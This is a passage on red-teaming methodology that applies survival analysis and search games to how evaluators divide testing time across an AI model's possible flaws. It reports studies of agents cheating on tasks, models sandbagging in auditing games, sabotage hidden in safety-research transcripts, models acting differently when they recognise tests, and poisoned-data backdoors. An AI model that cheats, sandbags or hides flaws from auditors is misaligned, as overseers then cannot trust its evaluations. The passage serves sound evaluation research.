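Survival analysis, long used in medical statistics, studies how the chance of an event changes over time. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply it to red-teaming in *Helpful to a Fault*, arguing that a plain success rate ignores the effort an attack takes. Their automated system uses language models to play a user who pursues an illicit task over a conversation with an AI agent. For each task, the system tries up to ten strategies, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stops at the first success. The tasks cover 44 harmful behaviours, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 cases.

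Search time here is the number of strategies tried up to and including the first success. The discovery curve shows the share of cases in which the system has succeeded within a given number of strategies. If every case had the same detection probability α, the curve would be 1 − (1 − α)^s after s strategies. Cases with no success after all ten strategies are "censored", meaning that the analysis records only that they would have taken more than ten.

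Talokar and colleagues summarize a curve by adding up its heights over the ten strategies. Suppose a red team breaks half the cases for each of two models. If every success comes on the first strategy with one model and on the tenth with the other, the totals are 5 and 0.5, although the success rates are identical.

The scores are a rough sign that detection chances differ between cases. The system's score for GPT-5.1, based on how much of each harmful task the agent completed, was 29.7% with five strategies and 34.1% with ten. If every case had the same chance and the score were a simple success rate, five more strategies would have raised it to about 51%. Doubling the number of strategies added 3 to 5 percentage points for each of the five models tested.

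The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones have failed. It is close to the detection probability of the next look, except that it doesn't assume there is anything to find. A case that no strategy could break has a hazard of zero, and after ten failed strategies it looks the same as a case that the eleventh would have broken.

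Talokar and colleagues used hazards to compare languages. In their model, each harmful task has its own baseline hazard, and each language multiplies that baseline by a constant, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that each strategy is about twice as likely to succeed in that language as in English on the same task. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, with those that exclude 1 in bold.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
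|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

The results do not show the pattern found in earlier studies of chatbots, where models were easier to break in languages with less training data. Even if language made no difference, about one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance, so results that only narrowly exclude it, such as French for Gemini 3 Flash, deserve some caution.

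If hazards were used as detection probabilities and looks took equally long in every language, an evaluator of Qwen3-Next would give Telugu between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many hours as English. An evaluator of Gemini 3 Flash would give Urdu between 50% and 85% as many hours as English. Evaluators would therefore have to divide hours among languages differently for each model. In the conversations, the Qwen3-Next agent often agreed to the harmful task in Hindi or Telugu but used its tools badly, so the result did not count as a success. A hazard can be low because a flaw is hard to trigger or because the model is bad at doing harm, and the second may change when the model improves.

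### From a rate to a number of runs

An evaluator can use published failure rates to estimate how many runs a test needs. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan listed how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling the scoring system instead of doing the work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If runs are independent and the rate is the same in each, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − rate) runs. That is 373 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 36 for Gemini 4 Neon.

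These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and the agent may cheat more often in some than in others. A rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. An evaluator who knew which scenario it was would need only 14 runs, while one who made all 373 runs in a different scenario would find no cheating. Spreading the runs evenly over all 25 would give about the calculated chance of detection, but only if the evaluator's own tasks resembled the tracker's.

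The rates are also uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that testers ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once, a tester would need 72 runs at the central estimate, but from 37 to 249 within the interval.

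Gray Swan also holds public red-teaming competitions, and the results suggest that detection chances vary among testers. Across 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have broken a model. Only 1,179 of the participants did. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to skill. Still, an average over all testers is a poor guide to what any one tester will find.

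### False alarms and missed failures

In the search game, the searcher knows when they have found the hider. A red team has to judge whether each output is a failure, and the judge, whether a person or a model, makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criteria that define a real failure from the judge used as a proxy for them. Testers want to know whether an output meets the criteria, but they see only the judge's verdicts.

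If a judge recognizes only a share r of the failures that occur, the detection probability α falls to αr. Talokar and colleagues had people check their automated judges. The judge that decided whether a stage of a harmful task was complete recognized 94% of the completed stages in 260 samples, and 99% of the stages it marked as complete were complete. With an r of 0.94, a detection probability of 0.1 becomes 0.094, which hardly matters. A judge that always overlooks one kind of harm is a much bigger problem, because it puts a ceiling on the chance of detection that more looks cannot raise, as in Garnaev's model.

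False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.8% of runs, and a judge catches 94% of those but also flags 1% of the good runs. It flags about 1.74% of all runs, and more than half of those flags are wrong. If half the runs were bad, about 99% of the same judge's flags would be right, so its precision on one set of samples can be a poor guide to its precision on a set with a different failure rate.

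Repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely. If a tester draws 50 outputs from a prompt and counts the prompt as a failure when the judge flags any of them, a 1% false alarm rate per output marks about 40% of harmless prompts as failures. The measured success rate rises with the number of samples even if the model never misbehaves.

Detection can depend more on what the judge examines than on how accurately it judges. A judge that checks only whether a model passed a task, for example, would never detect that the model cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark, and in 3.4% of successful runs. These rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators and cover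 different models, but differences between the models alone probably don't explain a hundredfold range.

The instructions in a test also affect the result. In the same study, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning against it, although four models cheated more when warned. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an evaluator would need 8 runs at the higher rate and 34 at the lower. Each rate applies to a particular combination of model, task and instructions, so neither is the model's true detection probability.

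### What a look costs

Search time has to include everything a look uses. For automated tests, that starts with the tokens the target model reads and writes. Each of the 176 cases in the experiments of Talokar and colleagues could take up to 100 turns, so testing one model in one language could take up to 17,600 turns. Every turn also needed one model to write the message and one or two more to judge the answer. The realistic test by Jones and colleagues used 10,000 prompts with at least 100 outputs each, or at least a million outputs in total. They suggest reducing this number by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the most dangerous.

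Checking a test's results by hand often takes longer than running the test. If an automated run produces 1,000 outputs and 1% are false alarms that each take an expert 15 minutes to dismiss, the run requires two and a half hours of expert time, even if the model finished in five minutes. In that case, a better judge would lower t more than a faster model would.

An evaluator would need figures for expert hours in each domain to set t, but these do not seem to be public. The closest figures are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes a different kind of work, an independent research group's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in credits for running models. At $200 an hour and eight hours a day, their time there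 would have cost less than $30,000, though they presumably also worked elsewhere. An evaluator who counted only expert hours could therefore leave out most of the cost.

When a look uses both hours and money, they must be converted to a single unit to calculate the index. Suppose an hour of expert time costs $100, and a look at location 3 uses $400 of tokens as well as its four hours. The tokens are equivalent to another four hours, so t is eight hours. If tokens cost almost nothing at the other two locations, location 3's t/α doubles to 80 hours and the total rises from 52 to 92 hours. If the tokens come from a separate budget that the team won't exhaust, the team can leave them out, and t is four hours again.

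A team may have to build a test environment once for each location, before its first search there. Since an optimal searcher uses every location, the team has to build all of these environments. If that takes ten of the 52 hours, 42 are left for searching, and the guarantee falls from 63% to 55%. Combining two locations that can share an environment might then be worth a somewhat coarser partition.

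### When the detection probability is wrong

These difficulties make it likely that an evaluator's α is wrong, perhaps by a large factor. Suppose the evaluator believes that α is 0.1 at location 3, but it is really 0.01. The ten looks that fit into 40 hours then find a flaw at that location with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The evaluator reports a guaranteed detection probability of 63% when it is really about 10%. Someone who started with a 50% probability of a flaw at location 3 would lower it to 27% after a fruitless search, when it should still be about 48%.

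In general, if the true detection probability at a location is k times the assumed one, a search that equalizes the assumed chances finds a flaw there with probability

1 − exp(−kT/Σ(t/α)),

where the sum uses the assumed values. The true guarantee depends on the location with the smallest k. If every α is too high by a factor of two, the division of hours is still right, but the guarantee is 39% instead of 63%.

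The table shows what happens in a 52-hour search with divisible time, which helps assess whether a cautious evaluator should plan with the lowest plausible α.

| Assumed α at location 3 | Hours at locations 1, 2 and 3 | Guarantee if α is 0.1 | Guarantee if α is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 10, 40 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.1, 5.7, 45.2 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.3, 1.3, 50.5 | 12% | 12% |

Planning for an α of 0.01 raises the guarantee by only about two percentage points if α is 0.01, because 52 hours are far too few to search such a location well. If α is 0.1, the same plan lowers the guarantee from 63% to 12%, because it takes nearly all the time away from locations 1 and 2. The mistake about α distorts the evaluator's confidence much more than it distorts the division of hours.

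The evaluator will not discover the mistake from the search in time. Ten failed looks at location 3 are only 2.6 times as likely with an α of 0.01 as with 0.1, and the evaluator would also see ten failures if there were no flaw. Even with a planted flaw, an α of 0.1 would become implausible at the usual 5% level only after 29 failures in a row, which would take 116 hours. An evaluator who cannot rule out 0.01 would do well to keep to 2, 10 and 40 hours but quote a guarantee of 10%.

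## Who or what does the hiding

Splitting 52 hours into 2, 10 and 40 is the best defence against an opponent who knows the plan and puts the flaw where the plan works worst. The moonshiner was such an opponent. In red-teaming, at least five people or things could be the opponent. How well each one fits the model depends on whether it chooses the flaw's location, whether it knows how the evaluator will search, and whether it loses what the evaluator gains, as a zero-sum game requires.

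| Candidate | Chooses the location? | Knows the plan? | Loses what the evaluator gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants a flaw | Yes | Perhaps partly | Mostly |
| A model that behaves differently under test | No, but it can weaken looks | It may recognise a test | Unclear |
| A trainer who patches what tests reveal | Only by seeming to move the flaw | Yes, from test reports | Only partly |
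| Attackers after launch | No | Sometimes | Yes, but they are searching too |
| Chance | No | No | No |

Someone who deliberately plants a flaw fits the role of hider best. This could be a dishonest developer, an employee, or an outsider who slips poisoned examples into the training data. They may need little access, since Kim and colleagues report that around 250 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a flaw during a model's initial training, even as models and datasets grow. But a skilled planter would do better to use one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier than to hide a flaw where testers rarely look. These backdoors escape tests everywhere, so no division of hours helps against them.

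A model that behaves well when it recognises a test lowers the probability that the test will detect its flaws. People often call this hiding, although the model doesn't choose where its flaws are. If it recognised half of all tests, every α would halve, which, as before, would lower the guarantee to 39% without changing the best division of hours. If it recognised only half of the long tasks in location 3, perhaps because the test environments look artificial, the worst-case split would give that location even more of the time.

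There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what a task looks like. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they looked like safety research than when they didn't. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals. The paper also cites a study that found no model that sabotaged safety research spontaneously. These findings don't show that models plan against an evaluator's schedule.

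A trainer who fixes the flaws that tests reveal wants a safe model, as the evaluator does. But a trainer under pressure to launch may also want to pass the next test, and the quickest fix may cover little more than the prompts in the last test report. The flaw will then seem to be gone when an evaluator repeats those prompts, even if other prompts still trigger it.

Attackers who arrive after launch are rival searchers. The flaw already exists, and they win if they find it before someone repairs it. They are most likely to find the flaws that are easy to find, while the equalized plan assigns most hours to the location that is hardest to search.

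Chance probably determines the location of many flaws left by ordinary training. An evaluator looking for these flaws faces Koopman's wartime search problem, but without the probabilities that Koopman took as known.

### Auditing games

Auditing games are the closest thing in AI safety research to a real search game. A red team prepares models, some with a deliberate flaw, and a blue team has to identify the flawed ones without knowing what the red team did. The red team chooses the flaw, can prepare for the methods it expects the blue team to use, and wins when the blue team loses.

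*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. A blue team of three or four people examined five models for sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. A dangerous model that sandbagged could look harmless. Two of the models were sandbagging, one on many kinds of task and the other on only one, and three were harmless.

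In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, raising false alarms about all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers, which it called "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one harmless model, but became less sure about the sandbagger it had identified earlier, so it finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

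Part of the problem was how the blue team spent its time. It had to judge 21 combinations of model and task, so its 80 person-hours allowed less than four hours for each. It never trained any model on the hacking task where the second sandbagger underperformed, and it did not train one of the harmless models at all. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that such training would probably have caught the sandbagger and cleared the harmless model.

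Some of the mistakes would have happened even with more hours, because the red team had given some models odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious in transcripts and confused the measurements of internal activity. The classical search game has no false alarms, so its hider can't use decoys. In the running example, a decoy that took 20 hours to investigate would leave 32 hours for the search and cut the guarantee from 63% to 46%.

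Removing the flaw was easier than finding it. Training on a single correct answer to the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. If an easy repair works wherever the flaw is, an evaluator has less need to locate it. Taylor and colleagues warn that flaws planted this way may be easier to remove than natural ones, and that one blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate detection rates.

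In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had teams without inside knowledge look for an objective that a model had learned in training. Taylor and colleagues' later game added harmless models designed to provoke false alarms. The instructions for AI auditors in *AuditBench* (2026) are closer to the classical search game, because they reveal that the model has a planted behaviour. To get credit, the auditor has to name the specific behaviour and what activates it.

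Shenoy and colleagues offer some evidence on how much a hider gains by choosing where to hide. One human researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five AI-assisted auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each record and judged whether it was sabotaged and how. At the threshold of suspicion where they caught 51% of the sabotaged records, they also flagged 31% of the honest ones.

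The sabotaged records contained 33 acts of sabotage, and a human auditor who examined a record fully identified a given act in it only 17% of the time. (The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, identified 32% without running any experiments.) Each record had between three and six human audits. If all the acts had been equally easy to find and the audits independent, at least one auditor would have fully identified about 59% of them. The actual figure was 42%, and no auditor even partly identified 48% of the acts, so some hiding places were evidently much harder to search than others.

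Before seeing any audits, the researcher rated how easy each sabotage would be to catch, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the auditors' success. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if the researcher had used only the attacks rated hardest to catch, the auditors' average score for identifying the sabotage would have fallen from about 25% to zero. The score gives half credit for partial answers and more weight to major acts. The zero is based on only two attacks, and the auditors were no less suspicious of those records than of the rest. Still, the result agrees with the search game, which predicts that a hider who knows the detection probabilities, even roughly, will do better than one who picks a place at random.

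### A flaw that moves

A hider who stays put gets easier to find as the searcher rules out other places. Norris let the hider move after each look. If moving carries no penalty, the hider restores the equalizing probabilities every time, so the searcher learns nothing from a failed look. The searcher's best reply is to choose each place to look at random, independently of earlier looks, with probability proportional to 1/α.

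In the running example, these probabilities are 2/17, 5/17 and 10/17. Each look then has a 1/17 chance of success wherever the hider is, since (2/17) × 0.5, (5/17) × 0.2 and (10/17) × 0.1 all equal 1/17. The search therefore takes an average of 17 looks, with an average length of 52/17 hours, which gives the 52 hours stated earlier for this game. The hours still divide in the ratio 2:10:40, but the order has to be unpredictable throughout. A hider who can't move can guarantee 50.2 hours, so being free to move adds less than two hours.

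When moving carries a penalty, the evader has to weigh it against the extra time that moving gains. With two boxes, Norris found that there is usually a finite penalty above which the evader should never move. Below it, the searcher can use the record of past looks but still has to make some choices at random. With three or more boxes, the game is so complicated that Norris thought efficient exact solutions were unlikely. The searcher can always use the random rule for moves without a penalty, which limits the evader to the same average however large the penalty is.

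Never retesting a location would be a mistake, because a flaw that could move into a tested location would go undetected there. *Optimum Evasion Versus Systematic Search* (Efron, 1963) analyses searches that never repeat a location and proves that the evader's best strategy is never to return to a previous hiding place.

In red-teaming, flaws are most likely to move when someone retrains the model. Suppose an evaluator spends 26 hours on one version and 26 on the next. If the update could have put the flaw anywhere, only the second 26 hours count for the version that launches, and the guarantee is 39% instead of the 63% it would be if all 52 hours counted.

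Repairs can also make a flaw seem to have moved when it hasn't. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which an evaluator looks for jailbreaks and a trainer fine-tunes the model against them. The evaluator can transform one jailbreak into others. In the simplest version, the variants lie on a circle, and each repair covers those within a certain distance. If that distance is below a critical threshold, the evaluator can keep the miss ratio constant for a number of rounds that grows linearly.

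If a miss means a jailbreak that the repairs fail to cover, narrow repairs make little difference. For example, if 100 variants form a circle and each repair covers one variant and its two neighbours, at least 70 still work after ten repairs. If each repair covers a variant and the 20 on each side, three well-placed repairs can cover the whole circle.

Real repairs seem to be fairly narrow. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on adversarial prompts. How often the models then refused a new prompt depended strongly on how similar it was to those used in the repair. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audit that ignores the trainer's response can't tell a genuine fix from a memorised patch. After a repair, the old prompts may have a detection probability of zero even though the flaw is still in the same location. The evaluator should therefore search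 that location again with new prompts, including some quite unlike the old ones.

### Security games and the price of pessimism

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games to assign evaluators. In these games, a defender commits to a plan for using limited resources, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. The payoffs depend on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender has covered it. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles airport have used such games to schedule patrols. In the version for AI, the resources are human experts and weaker AI models, and the targets are types of task.

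The adversary in this proposal can be an attacker who exploits lightly monitored areas, or it can represent uncertainty about where failures occur. Under the second reading, nobody is hiding anything, and the evaluator plans for the worst case because the probabilities are unknown. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary and suggest studying weaker ones.

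Planning for the worst case can lower the average chance of finding the flaw, as the running example shows. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in each of the three locations. An evaluator who wants the best average chance of finding it should spend each hour at the location where that hour raises the chance most. If the flaw is at a given location, the chance of having found it after x hours there grows at a rate of λ exp(−λx). If time can be divided freely, the best split makes this rate the same at every location.

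| Plan | Hours at locations 1, 2 and 3 | Chance at each location | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 7.2, 20.0, 24.7 | 97%, 87%, 46% | 77% |
| Worst case | 2, 10, 40 | 63%, 63%, 63% | 63% |

If the probabilities really are equal, the worst-case split does 13 percentage points worse than the plan based on equal probabilities, although it does 17 points better at location 3. If locations 1 and 2 share the remaining probability equally, the worst-case split does better overall only when location 3 has a probability above about 63%, nearly twice what the equal prior gives it. The worst-case split is also the best plan for someone who believes the hider's own probabilities of 4%, 19% and 77%. An evaluator who has no opponent to fear, and wouldn't put the chance of location 3 anywhere near 77%, is probably giving up too much to guard against the worst case.

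Equal probabilities are hardly a neutral choice, though, because they depend on how the evaluator divides the search into locations. If the evaluator splits location 3 into browser tasks and file tasks, as in the earlier example, and gives all four locations equal probabilities, the two halves together receive 31 hours instead of 25, even though the model hasn't changed. The worst-case split still gives them 40 hours, provided that the evaluator measures the detection probabilities again. An evaluator with no real evidence about where flaws are has more reason to use the worst-case split than one who can support a prior with data.

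### Using a prediction

An evaluator often has a hunch about where a model's flaws are but can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. For example, red-teamers may have found most of an earlier model's flaws in short English conversations without knowing whether the new model is similar. Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, study searchers in this position. The searcher has a prediction, which is a set of boxes that may contain the hider. A strategy's consistency is its worst expected search time if the prediction is right, and its robustness is its worst expected search time whether or not the prediction is right. Lower is better for both, but beyond a certain point a searcher can improve one only by making the other worse.

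When there are two boxes, each look takes one hour, and a look in the correct box succeeds with probability 1/2, the value of the game without a prediction is 3.5 hours. If the prediction names box 1, the searcher can begin with some extra looks there and then alternate between the boxes, starting with box 2.

| Opening looks at box 1 | Average time if the prediction is right | Average time if it is wrong |
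|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 | 2.25 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 2.125 hours | 7 hours |

Even a searcher who knew that the hider was in box 1 would need two hours on average. Each additional opening look halves the gap between the expected search time and those two hours if the prediction is right, but adds a full hour if it is wrong, so the gain from further looks soon becomes small compared with the possible loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that these strategies, and random mixtures of neighbouring ones, give the best possible trade-offs.

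The searcher can toss a coin to decide whether to trust the prediction completely or ignore it, but this works only if looks never miss. If they can miss, a searcher who trusts the prediction completely never leaves box 1, so a wrong prediction makes the expected search time infinite. The solution for looks that can miss requires the same detection probability in every box, so it doesn't cover the running example.

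With a deadline and divisible time, however, the same idea is easy to apply. Suppose the prediction is that the flaw is in location 1 or 2. The evaluator chooses how many hours to give location 3 and divides the rest between locations 1 and 2 in the ratio 1:5, so that a flaw in either is equally likely to be detected.

| Hours at location 3 | Chance if the prediction is right | Chance if it is wrong | Best plan if the prediction's chance of being right is |
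|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 63% | 23% |
| 30 | 84% | 53% | 47% |
| 20 | 93% | 39% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 22% | 89% |
| 0 | 99% | 0% | 96% or more |

Taking the first ten hours from location 3 gains 21 percentage points if the prediction is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Taking the last ten gains less than 2 points and loses 22 in the same cases. An evaluator should therefore act on even a moderately reliable prediction, but would need to be 96% sure of it to leave location 3 out entirely. Choosing between the first and last plans by coin toss gives 81% and 32%, both worse than the results of spending 20 hours at location 3.

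### Unequal harm

A missed flaw may do more harm in some locations than in others. Kim and colleagues point out that coding errors may be common but relatively harmless, while medical errors may be rarer but far more harmful. Let h be the harm from a missed flaw at a location. After x hours there, the expected remaining harm from a flaw is h exp(−λx). This is the quantity to equalize across locations, as in the earlier example with doubled harm at location 3.

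Suppose a flaw in location 2 does five units of harm and a flaw in location 1 or 3 does one. Location 2 then needs 10 × ln 5, or about 16, extra hours to bring its expected remaining harm down to the level of the others. Dividing the other 36 hours among all three locations in the original proportions gives totals of about 1.4, 23 and 27.6 hours. The chance of detection is 90% at location 2 and 50% at each of the others, so the expected remaining harm is 0.5 units at every location. The original split would have left 1.84 units at location 2.

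The hider's best probabilities don't change. An extra hour at a location reduces expected harm at a rate of pλ × h exp(−λx). Since h exp(−λx) is now the same everywhere, the hider still keeps the searcher indifferent by making pλ equal across locations. The hider still uses location 2 only 19% of the time, even though a flaw there is five times as bad, because the searcher now spends more time there.

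When flaws in some locations do more harm than flaws in others, an evaluator may be right to skip a location. If a flaw in location 1 did less than 35% as much harm as a flaw in either of the others, the evaluator should give location 1 no time. Even if all 52 hours went to locations 2 and 3, a flaw hidden in either would do more expected harm than a flaw in location 1 that was certain to be missed. In the game without a deadline, however, an optimal searcher never skips a location.

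An evaluator who trusts a prior can minimise average harm instead. With equal probabilities and the same fivefold harm at location 2, the best split is about 6.6, 33 and 12.3 hours for locations 1, 2 and 3. Average remaining harm falls to 0.32 units, but a flaw in location 3 would go undetected 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues want the payoffs to reflect rare but extreme harm more than average error, and see defining such payoffs as a central difficulty.

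Harm can also differ between locations because other people are more likely to find some missed flaws than others. A missed flaw does little damage if no attacker or ordinary user comes across it. If attackers have the same detection rates as the evaluator and spend 20 hours on each location before the flaw is repaired, they would find a missed flaw almost certainly at location 1, 86% of the time at location 2 and 39% of the time at location 3. To equalize the chance that the evaluator misses a flaw and the attackers then find it, the evaluator would need to spend about 3.5, 16 and 32.5 hours on locations 1, 2 and 3. That chance would then be 17% at each location, compared with 37% at location 1 under the original split.

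If attackers have much more time, they will find any flaw that remains, so the best split returns to 2, 10 and 40 hours. If they have very little time, their chance of finding a flaw is nearly proportional to λ. The best split then equalizes λ exp(−λx) across locations, which gives 7, 20 and 25 hours, the same as for equal probabilities. An evaluator who expects quick repairs after launch can therefore justify spending more time on the easy locations without any prior about where the flaw is.

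### Publishing the plan

An evaluator who publishes a testing plan makes the work easier for others to check, but also lets any hider use the plan to choose a location. This does not weaken the worst-case split, which guarantees a 63% chance of detection at every location even if the hider knows the plan. With the split for equal probabilities, a hider who read the plan would choose location 3, and the chance of detection would fall from an average of 77% to 46%.

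If the plan includes a random choice, the evaluator can publish the probabilities but has to keep the outcome secret until the search is over. In the earlier example, where a coin toss decides which of two identical locations gets the third look, the guarantee falls from 62.5% to 50% if the hider learns how the coin landed. If the hider can move between looks, the evaluator also has to conceal each look until it happens.

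Publishing a plan may even help when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose someone who plants a flaw gains G if it escapes detection and loses L if it doesn't. With a 63% chance of detection, planting it is worthwhile only if 0.37G is more than 0.63L. The published plan therefore deters anyone whose L is more than about 58% of G, but only if they believe the evaluator will carry it out.

It is also useful to assume that the plan is fully public, even for an evaluator who would rather keep it private. Kim and colleagues make this argument about audits of the human feedback used in training. Outsiders can often learn something about which samples the auditors recheck, and a policy that works when outsiders know a lot should also work when they know less.

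Revealing the prompts differs from publishing the hours because the detection probabilities assume that tests are a fair sample of their location. A trainer who knows the exact prompts can fix the model's behavior on those prompts and little else. The prompts' detection probability then falls to zero, even though the published hours stay the same.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a similar problem with benchmarks. A developer sees the evaluator's rules and then trains a model to score as well as possible. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves out some that matter to society, the developer has no reason to work on the omitted tasks. If the evaluator publishes only a rule for drawing a task at random, the developer has to prepare for any task that might be drawn. How well this works depends on which tasks the developer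 expects, and the loss to society is at most proportional to the distance between those tasks and the tasks that matter.

A score based on one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would want to draw several. But if the developer sees the tasks after each round, it learns what the evaluator tends to ask. With k tasks per round and N tasks in total, the upper limit on the loss after m rounds is proportional to km/(km + N). If there are 1,000 tasks and each round reveals 50, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counteract this by continually adding newly discovered tasks. A red team could likewise publish its split of 2, 10 and 40 hours every year, as long as it wrote new prompts each time and kept looking for locations missing from its list.

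## One hidden flaw or many

The search game ends when the searcher finds the target. Most red teams expect a model to have many flaws, so they write up the first one and keep looking. How they should spend the remaining hours depends on what they count as progress, and for some measures of progress the best choice is the opposite of the best choice in the game.

### Successes, different flaws and guarantees

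Suppose each of the three locations in the running example contains one flaw, and a team has 52 hours to divide among them. If the team counts every test that triggers a flaw, including flaws it already knows about, an hour yields an average of 0.5 successes at location 1, 0.1 at location 2 and 0.025 at location 3. The team should therefore spend all its time at location 1, where it can expect 26 successes. The worst-case split of 2, 10 and 40 hours yields an average of one success at each location, or three in total.

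If the team counts each flaw only once, the best plan lies between these two.

| Aim | Hours at locations 1, 2 and 3 | Successes, with repeats | Different flaws found | Lowest chance at any location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | 52, 0, 0 | 26 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Most different flaws | 7.2, 20.0, 24.7 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 46% |
| Best guarantee | 2, 10, 40 | 3 | 1.9 | 63% |

The plan in the middle row is also the best for finding a single flaw that is equally likely to be in each location. The chance of finding that flaw is the average of the three detection chances, and the expected number of different flaws found is their sum, so the same plan maximizes both.

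Location 3 gets 77% of the time under one aim and none under another. In the search game, an easy location soon stops being worth searching again, because a flaw there would probably have been found already, but when repeat finds count, it stays worth searching.

### Bandits and Thompson sampling

If red-teaming is scored by the number of successful attacks, it becomes a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler tries to win as much as possible from slot machines, called arms, with unknown chances of paying out. In red-teaming, an arm might be a harm category or an attack method, and a successful attack is a win. The gambler has to balance exploration, trying arms to learn about them, against exploitation, playing the arm that looks best. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) measures a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it wins on average than playing the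 best arm every time.

Thompson sampling handles this balance with random draws. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one value from each, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. Suppose every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and one arm has succeeded in three of four tries while another is untried. The first arm's average draw is 2/3 and the second's is 1/2, but the untried arm still has the higher draw a third of the time. If the untried arm is then played once and fails, that falls to one time in seven. An arm that keeps failing is played less and less often, but its chance of another try never reaches zero.

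Two simpler rules are common alternatives. Epsilon-greedy plays the arm with the best record so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's observed success rate, with larger bonuses for arms tried less often, and plays the arm with the highest total.

UCB's total is an index like the one in the search game, and both players pick the option with the highest index. But the searcher gains only from the first success, while the gambler gains from every success. Each failure lowers a location's index by a known proportion because the searcher knows α. A success raises an arm's index, so the gambler tends to go back to it. The gambler also learns only a success rate, which combines how common flaws are with how easy they are to find.

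Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, study a problem between these two, in which the searcher wants many finds but gains nothing from finding the same item twice. They had power grids in mind, where an operator has a few minutes to identify as many dangerous faults as possible. The searcher draws items from several sources. If no two sources can produce the same item of interest, the best next source is the one most likely to produce something new.

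Suppose a team has three prompt generators, each drawing from its own 1,000 equally likely prompts. In the first, 40% of the prompts each expose a different flaw, and in the other two, 10% do. The team wants to continue until each generator has less than a 5% chance of exposing a new flaw on its next draw. After x draws, about exp(−x/1,000) of a generator's prompts remain unused, so the first generator needs 1,000 × ln(0.4/0.05), or about 2,080 draws, and the others need about 690 each, for a total of about 3,470. If the team used the generators equally, it would need about 2,080 draws from each, or about 6,240 in total.

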